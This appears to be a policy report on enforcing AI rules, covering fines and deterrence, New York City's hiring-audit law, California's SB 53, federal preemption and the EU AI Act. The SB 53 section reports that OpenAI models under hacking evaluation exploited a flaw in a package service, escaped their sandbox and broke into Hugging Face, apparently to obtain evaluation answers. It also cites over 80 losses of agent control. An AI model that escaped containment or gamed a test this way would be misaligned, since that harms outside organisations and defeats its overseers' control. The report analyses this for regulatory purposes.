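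Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove two of its models with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the US limit. They published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Road tests published in 2014 found that new diesel cars of several makes, not only Volkswagen, emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides.

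From September 2017 the EU also required new car models to pass a road test, and it replaced the laboratory cycle with a longer and more realistic one. At first, cars on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The EU reduced this to 1.43 times from 2020 and 1.1 times from 2023. The new tests made a large difference, but they came six years after the European Commission's own scientists reported high emissions on the road in 2011.

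A better test also substantially reduced the carbon dioxide gap, to about 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018, but by 2022 it had widened again to 14%. In 2024 the Commission reported that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure on the road, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

Independent checks under real driving conditions exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which the laboratory procedure would not have caught. For AI, the nearest equivalent is checking records of what a model did for real customers. Such checks may be more necessary for AI, because a model may learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so.

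### Remedies and what they cost

A government can try to write rules that keep working for longer as AI changes, using purpose-based rules and anti-avoidance clauses. It can also try to write and replace rules faster, by delegating the power to update them and setting up standing boards.

A purpose-based rule states the result that a company must achieve and leaves the method open. For example, it might require developers to show that a model cannot give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, rather than prescribe 12 tests. That requirement would still apply to a new kind of model. Manheim and colleagues prefer principles like this and cite research that principles lead to better auditing than detailed rules, though they think some minimum rules are also necessary. However, auditors find principles harder to check. A developer and its auditor could argue for months about what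 counts as "meaningful help".

An anti-avoidance clause lets officials act against avoidance even when it breaks no specific rule. Tax authorities have long used such clauses. Britain's applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an independent panel gives its opinion on each case. The gray zone in the 2023 chip rule had a similar aim, but its numerical boundary gave Nvidia another limit to design around. The 2026 rule relies more on discretion. BIS may now tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

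The main objection to broad rules is that companies can't predict what they mean, and the 2026 chip rule is a good example. BIS now says that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", always covered renting, at least where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. But it had advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may now have to report themselves for breaking a rule they had no good way of knowing about. WilmerHale adds that the new rule leaves important terms undefined, including "remote access" itself, and may go beyond what the law allows.

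This kind of uncertainty discourages harmless as well as harmful business, and gives officials room to favour some companies over others. A court may also strike the rule down. Governments can reduce the problem by applying new interpretations only to future conduct, and by giving companies a binding answer before they launch a product. They could also let developers satisfy a broad duty by following a detailed standard, but only until a fixed date. These measures require expert staff and take longer than announcing a new interpretation of an old rule and applying it to past conduct.

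Delegated updating lets an agency change a rule's details without a new law. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold this way, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. BIS has more freedom than either because it can put a rule into force before inviting comments. In the model, this makes d very small. But an agency with this power can loosen rules as quickly as it tightens them, as happened with the H20, and companies have more reason to lobby it.

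Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. They argue that publishing one-off standards is harmful because they go out of date, contradict one another, and leave nobody in charge of deciding when one no longer applies. The board would continuously write and update audit methods and answer questions about how they apply to new cases. Working groups would handle particular uses of AI, such as medicine and policing. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would take part, but the board would be independent of the companies it covered. It would set out what auditors must examine and report, while governments would decide which risks were unacceptable.

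A board like this would keep its staff and expertise between editions, which JTC 21's critics would probably welcome. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that such a board would not prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the people who regulate it. Developers would also supply much of its expertise, so it could end up with the same imbalance as the European committees.

Their main model for a permanent AI board is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and was slow to close a loophole on leases. One test in a 1976 rule required a company to show a lease as a debt if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies arranged leases worth 89%. Although the board had full-time staff throughout and leases are relatively simple, it didn't begin work on a replacement until 2006. It published the new rule in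 2016 and applied it to listed companies from 2019. A permanent board for AI would also need deadlines, and an expiry date on each standard would be one way to set them.

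## Penalties, inspections and compliance with AI rules so far

A company has little financial reason to follow a rule if breaking it costs less. Some penalties in the new AI laws are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue, and regulators have found few breaches without outside help. By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine against a frontier developer under a law written for AI. Time alone has not improved enforcement much. New York City's audit rule for hiring software, the longest-running of its kind, was still poorly enforced two years after it took effect. But weak enforcement isn't inevitable, since inspections have reduced injuries in ordinary workplaces.

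### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that someone detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has published a safety framework that promises a set of tests before each release. By skipping them, it could launch a model six weeks earlier and earn an extra $40 million.

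Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover saves $40 million by skipping tests it committed to in its published framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If the state treats the skipped tests as one violation, the developer comes out $39 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For this developer, 3% is $600 million, so skipping the tests is no longer profitable on average once the chance of the full fine reaches about 7%.

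| Chance of detection and punishment | Expected penalty, SB 53 (one violation) | Expected penalty, EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, so the EU column overstates the deterrent. If the typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment would have to exceed two-thirds for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. California's figure could be higher than shown, because a prosecutor might count each skipped test as a separate violation. Even with certain detection, though, it would take more than 40 violations for the penalties to outweigh the gain.

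The gap between the two laws' maximum fines widens as developers grow. If the invented company's revenue and its gain from cheating both doubled every year, after three years the gain would be $320 million, and the maximum fine would be $4.8 billion in the EU but still $1 million in California. A fixed cap therefore deters less with each year that legislators leave it unchanged.

### Reputation, lawsuits and whistleblowers

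Companies risk losing customers as well as being fined. If news of the skipped tests cost the invented developer 1% of a year's revenue in lost customers, or $200 million, a 20% chance of exposure would be enough to cancel the gain. This kind of deterrence depends on customers finding out and having a better developer to switch to, which they may not have when every large developer has had similar incidents.

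Regulators can also order a company to stop. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expected such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement. He thought having to withdraw a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a one-off payment. If a company cheated to launch six weeks early, a six-week suspension would remove most of the benefit.

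Lawsuits can punish harm that no AI rule covers. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court to order changes in how the companies operate. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident could cause damage worth ten times a developer's assets, the developer risks losing at most a tenth of that amount in court.

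Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, which matters a great deal under SB 53 because the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 bars developers from silencing employees who report serious dangers or violations. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can win only court orders and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). These remedies offer little to an engineer who may be giving up a career in a small industry. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, instead lets insiders report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

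America's securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be $300,000.

### A randomised test of inspections

The deterrence condition leaves out another effect of enforcement. An inspector may point out a hazard that managers hadn't noticed or had put off fixing, and the managers may then address it even if the fine is trivial.

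California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers measure the effects of inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection and inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

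Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the survival of the businesses. The estimated savings from fewer and cheaper injuries were roughly $355,000 per inspection over about five years. Managers might have hidden injuries instead of preventing them, but serious injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so the large fall in costs makes that explanation less likely.

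This is much better evidence than most AI enforcement has produced, because it measures harm and has a proper control group. But the inspectors could recognize an unguarded saw or a missing handrail, and could tell on the spot whether someone had fixed it. An inspector at an AI developer might see a test log and be unable to judge whether the test was any good. More years of research should help inspectors make that judgment, but regulators could start selecting companies for inspection at random now.

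### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 has applied in New York City since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and looked for these documents at 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The researchers couldn't show that any of the employers where they found neither document had broken the law, so the low rates may not mean that violations were widespread.

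The difficulty comes from how the city defined the tools. Suppose two employers buy the same software, which gives each applicant a score. The first bases 60% of its decision on the score, so the law applies. The second gives the score a weight of 30% and an interview 40%, so it doesn't have to audit the software, provided the score doesn't override its other reasons. The second employer's website shows no audit, but neither does the website of an employer that is breaking the law. An audit could also be missing because the employer used no such software, had yet to find an auditor, or had done an audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, because nobody outside can tell a breach from an exemption.

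An employer may have good financial reasons not to publish an audit with bad results. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased tools, but other laws forbid discrimination, and a published audit could help someone sue. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* calculates as at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. In the deterrence condition, G includes the cost of the lawsuit that the employer avoids by not publishing.

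In American discrimination cases, investigators often look more closely when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 80%. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller that called the city's first two years of enforcing the law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the expected cost of even the maximum yearly fine to a company is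 only about $32,000.

Those cases were also the easy ones to check, because the companies had published something. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

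Lack of time explains little of this. The department didn't use its workbook for checking companies or consult the city's own technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff, routing complaints properly and asking some employers to demonstrate their tools. Nobody appears to have repeated the student survey or the state's review since then, so it is unclear whether enforcement has improved. Researchers who collected every audit they could find had 116 by early November 2024, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many employers should have published one.

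New York could fix much of this by making every large employer file a short statement, including those that believe the law doesn't apply to them. A false statement would be a clear breach, and the city could check a random sample each year.

### Scores for voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, before governments passed laws on frontier AI, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight of the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%.

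The lowest marks were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A company with excellent security would still get zero if it said nothing about it, so these scores have the same weakness as the count of employers in New York. They are better evidence that companies don't prove their claims than that they break their promises.

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks on how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the 2022 post on AI timelines, was one of the graders. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%.

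Those low scores matter more now that SB 53, like the Illinois law, holds developers to frameworks they write and can revise themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades leading AI companies, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When the law enforces a company's own promises, more time may give companies more chances to weaken them.

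### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it was complying and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group argued that OpenAI should then have clarified the wording before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

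The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not the accusation has merit, vague wording in a framework is useful to the company later, and only the company can remove it.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

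SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and according to KQED, it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Under the four-factor formula, this was mainly a failure of fit. Better inspectors or larger fines would not have produced a report, because the law did not require one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

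Outsiders learned more because OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access records from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would "very roughly" have put California's AI policy two years ahead. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted the flaw in the sandbox. Still, auditors would have had the right to look, and California had time to set up the audits but chose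 not to.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

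Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. One relies on California's unfair competition law and the other on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering harm to a whole community. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeal court later reduced the fine to $302 million. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and either could matter more than the penalties.

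Officials have begun to fix the law. California's November recommendations on licensed auditors would also let the state set baseline standards itself, widen incident reporting and order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They came four months after the attack became public, which is fast for a government.

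### Who can enforce the rules in December 2026

Four enforcers matter most for frontier developers at the moment.

| Enforcer | Maximum fine | Action so far |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Suit against OpenAI under older laws |
| EU AI Office | Higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover | Information requests since late August |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Usually none for a first deceptive practice | Industry-wide investigation |
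| New York State | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, as the law starts in January 2027 |

The AI Office could use its powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal information requests later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. Because the law requires everyone to publish the same document, the office could find the missing summaries by looking, which New York City couldn't do with missing bias audits.

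In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Both had told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the office would not apply the rules to testing itself, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the office may have little power over a badly built sandbox until something escapes from it. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

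The AI Office probably has the most specialised knowledge of the four. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office can consult a panel of scientists that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and it has a scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems. But it may have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More time would help if the EU pays for the posts and can fill them.

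The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over dangers to consumers. The Reuters story *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, published by CNA, calls this the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The commission has no frontier AI law to enforce, so it relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can impose an order and fine the company for breaking it, as it did with Facebook seven years after the original order. The commission has investigators with long experience of technology companies, but little more than a thousand staff for all its consumer protection and competition work.

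California's Attorney General has lawyers who know consumer law well, and began building an in-house AI programme early in 2026, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Incident reports go to a different agency, which mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The state's Attorney General will bring the cases. The department's examiners are used to demanding documents from large, reluctant companies, but they will have to learn about AI models or hire people who already understand them.

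All the state enforcers also face federal attempts to override their laws. The staff they are hiring could find themselves with nothing to enforce.

### Paperwork and harm

Nearly all the evidence on AI compliance so far concerns documents: whether an employer posted an audit, whether a company disclosed its security practices, whether a framework covers the right headings. This evidence can reveal a failing regime, since a regulator that can't detect missing documents is unlikely to detect hidden dangers. But full compliance on paper would not establish that harm had fallen, as with Ontario's surgical checklists.

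The workplace study could measure harm because workers claim compensation when they are hurt, whether or not an inspector has visited. AI has no equivalent record yet. OpenAI's 80 losses of control are the closest figure to an injury count, but the company counted them itself, they range from minor to serious, and there is no figure for how many hours its agents ran. A developer with worse monitoring might report fewer incidents. The best independent evidence of the July attack came from its victim, which suggests that regulators should collect reports from organisations that AI agents attack as well as from the companies that run the agents.

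California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It will be anonymous and aggregated, and under the current definition it could leave out the Hugging Face attack. If the state widens the definition, the number of reported incidents will probably jump the following year, even if developers have become more careful.

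## Whether the rules stay in force and reach the leading developers

Compliance rules for AI help only while they are in force, and only if they bind the companies that build the most capable models. More time has mixed effects on whether the rules stay in force, and probably makes them less likely to bind those companies. In the United States, opponents have removed two early AI rules, but incidents and elections in 2026 made the remaining state laws more secure. Those laws cover the leading American developers, but they do much less about Chinese developers, who are some months behind, and almost nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

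### Rules that did not last

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. It made developers report safety test results to the government if they trained a model above the compute threshold that the state frontier laws later adopted. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reporting routine. Executive orders are among the easiest rules to remove because a new president can cancel them without anyone else's approval.

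In May 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home, but no company ever had to obey it. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, legislators who could not agree on amendments moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a judge approved the agreement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

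The new law mostly requires companies to inform people. They must give notice when an automated system influences an important decision, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The law is stricter than the first in one respect, since small businesses lose their exemption. But legislators dropped the broad risk assessments, along with the legal protection for companies that followed NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that got certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for that protection no longer gets it in Colorado. If companies expect this to happen again, they will start preparing later, which will give them a better case for the next postponement.

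The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws without passing a law itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports three federal actions since then. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's.

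No court has yet accepted that an order or a policy statement can do this, but pressure can stop a bill without a ruling. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a frontier AI bill that passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

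The time between passing a law and starting its main duties seems to be especially dangerous for it.

| Law | Passed | Main duties first due | Gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | July 2024 | August 2026 | 25 months | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Colorado's first AI law | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months | Replaced before it started |
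| Illinois frontier law | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | Not yet started |
| New York frontier law | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | Starts next month |
| California frontier law (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | In force |

Five laws are too few to prove much, and the two that legislators postponed also faced much larger opposition because they covered thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and manufacturers. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that companies have more to gain from lobbying before a law takes effect, when they can still avoid the whole cost of complying. Once they have hired staff and published documents, repeal saves them less, and they may want their competitors to keep paying too. Long preparation periods therefore improve audits and standards but also make it more likely that the law never takes effect.

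Even a small yearly risk of repeal adds up over a long timeline. If a law has a 10% chance of being repealed each year, it has a 73% chance of lasting three years but only a 35% chance of lasting ten. The risk may fall as the law becomes familiar, though, and legislators can also strengthen the law.

### Incidents, elections and tighter rules

American states mostly tightened their frontier AI rules during 2026. Illinois passed its law unanimously in the House and almost unanimously in the Senate. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and to an attack that used AI against a water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). California's November 2026 recommendations followed dozens of cases of models escaping from test environments. Besides the shutdown power and mandatory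 oversight, the recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

Incidents probably did more to speed up these laws than to create them. Illinois legislators voted in May, two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Legislators had introduced both of California's auditor bills in February 2025, so the governor had them on his desk when public alarm peaked in September 2026. This is an argument for more time, because an incident gives politicians a few months in which strict rules are popular, and a state that has spent years on a draft can use those months better than one that starts writing afterwards.

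Politicians can also respond to an incident with something weaker than legislation. On 29 September 2026 Trump announced that leading technology executives had signed a White House accord promising internal and external reviews of their AI. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text does leave open turning the measures into law (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). The same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Companies can cite an accord like this as a reason not to legislate.

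The elections of November 2026 favoured stricter rules. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some of that concern is about electricity bills, so it is a weak mandate for auditing frontier models. Still, Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a Republican primary, and he plans to introduce the bill again.

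### Federal legislation in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. By September it had been referred to two committees but had not advanced further, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

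In some ways the bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace. Developers would no longer decide alone what their safety frameworks require, because a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

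The fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a developer gained $40 million by skipping its tests and launching six weeks early. If its violation lasted those six weeks, it could owe up to $42 million under this bill, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

In return, states could not have imposed new rules requiring AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. An earlier draft from the same two representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

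The industry's case for a single federal law is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. The trade group CCIA counts 131 AI laws passed by state legislatures in 2025 (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If states define their terms differently, companies pay lawyers to compare the definitions, and auditors must learn several sets of criteria. CCIA's estimate that federal pre-emption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive, because nearly all of the savings depend on the group's own assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

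On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. California could then keep its plans for licensed auditors. The new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. After the Hugging Face attack, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had already pushed for rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and the bill would still need a way to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

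Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which leaves Democrats up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict federal law before January 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. A law that simply cancels the state rules has also become unlikely, because Democrats can block it in either house, so the state laws look safer than they did a year ago.

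### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, identified five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, enough capacity to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for Europe, a condition she calls non-divisibility.

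In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide and other governments to copy parts of it. They thought worldwide application was especially likely for large American companies selling high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed the duties for those systems, so nobody can yet test that prediction.

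The EU clearly has a large market, with about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world's economic output, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their main models there. Its capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful because the AI Office is small and, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), enforcement depends on coordinating regulators in many member states. More time would help the EU build that capacity if governments paid for the staff.

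The EU's AI rules are still stricter than those of the American states, but the gap is shrinking. The EU rules cover smaller models and carry far higher fines, while the states are adding audits and perhaps a shutdown power. The Brussels effect matters less to an American developer that already faces stricter rules at home.

The fourth condition is only half met. A developer can't avoid the EU's rules on selling to Europeans by moving its headquarters, because those customers stay in Europe. But it can train a model in Texas and use it internally without selling it to any European. If the main danger comes from internal use, the EU has much less leverage.

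Whether a developer can limit an EU rule's effects to Europe depends on which part of the product the rule affects. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so if a rule changes how a developer trains or tests its model, the change probably reaches customers everywhere. Turning off a feature for European users costs little. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but did not bring them to European iPhones until the following spring. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models and for Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the EU. Apple blamed competition law and Meta complained of unpredictable regulation, so neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act in particular. But both companies could serve other markets without following European rules there.

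Online privacy gives a longer record, because the EU's data protection law has applied since 2018. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) looked at 525 popular websites from several countries. Visitors from Germany and Spain triggered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. Many others showed them mainly in the EU, a pattern the study calls a "Brussels shield" because it protects only Europeans. After eight years of the law, many companies evidently still did not give visitors elsewhere the same protection.

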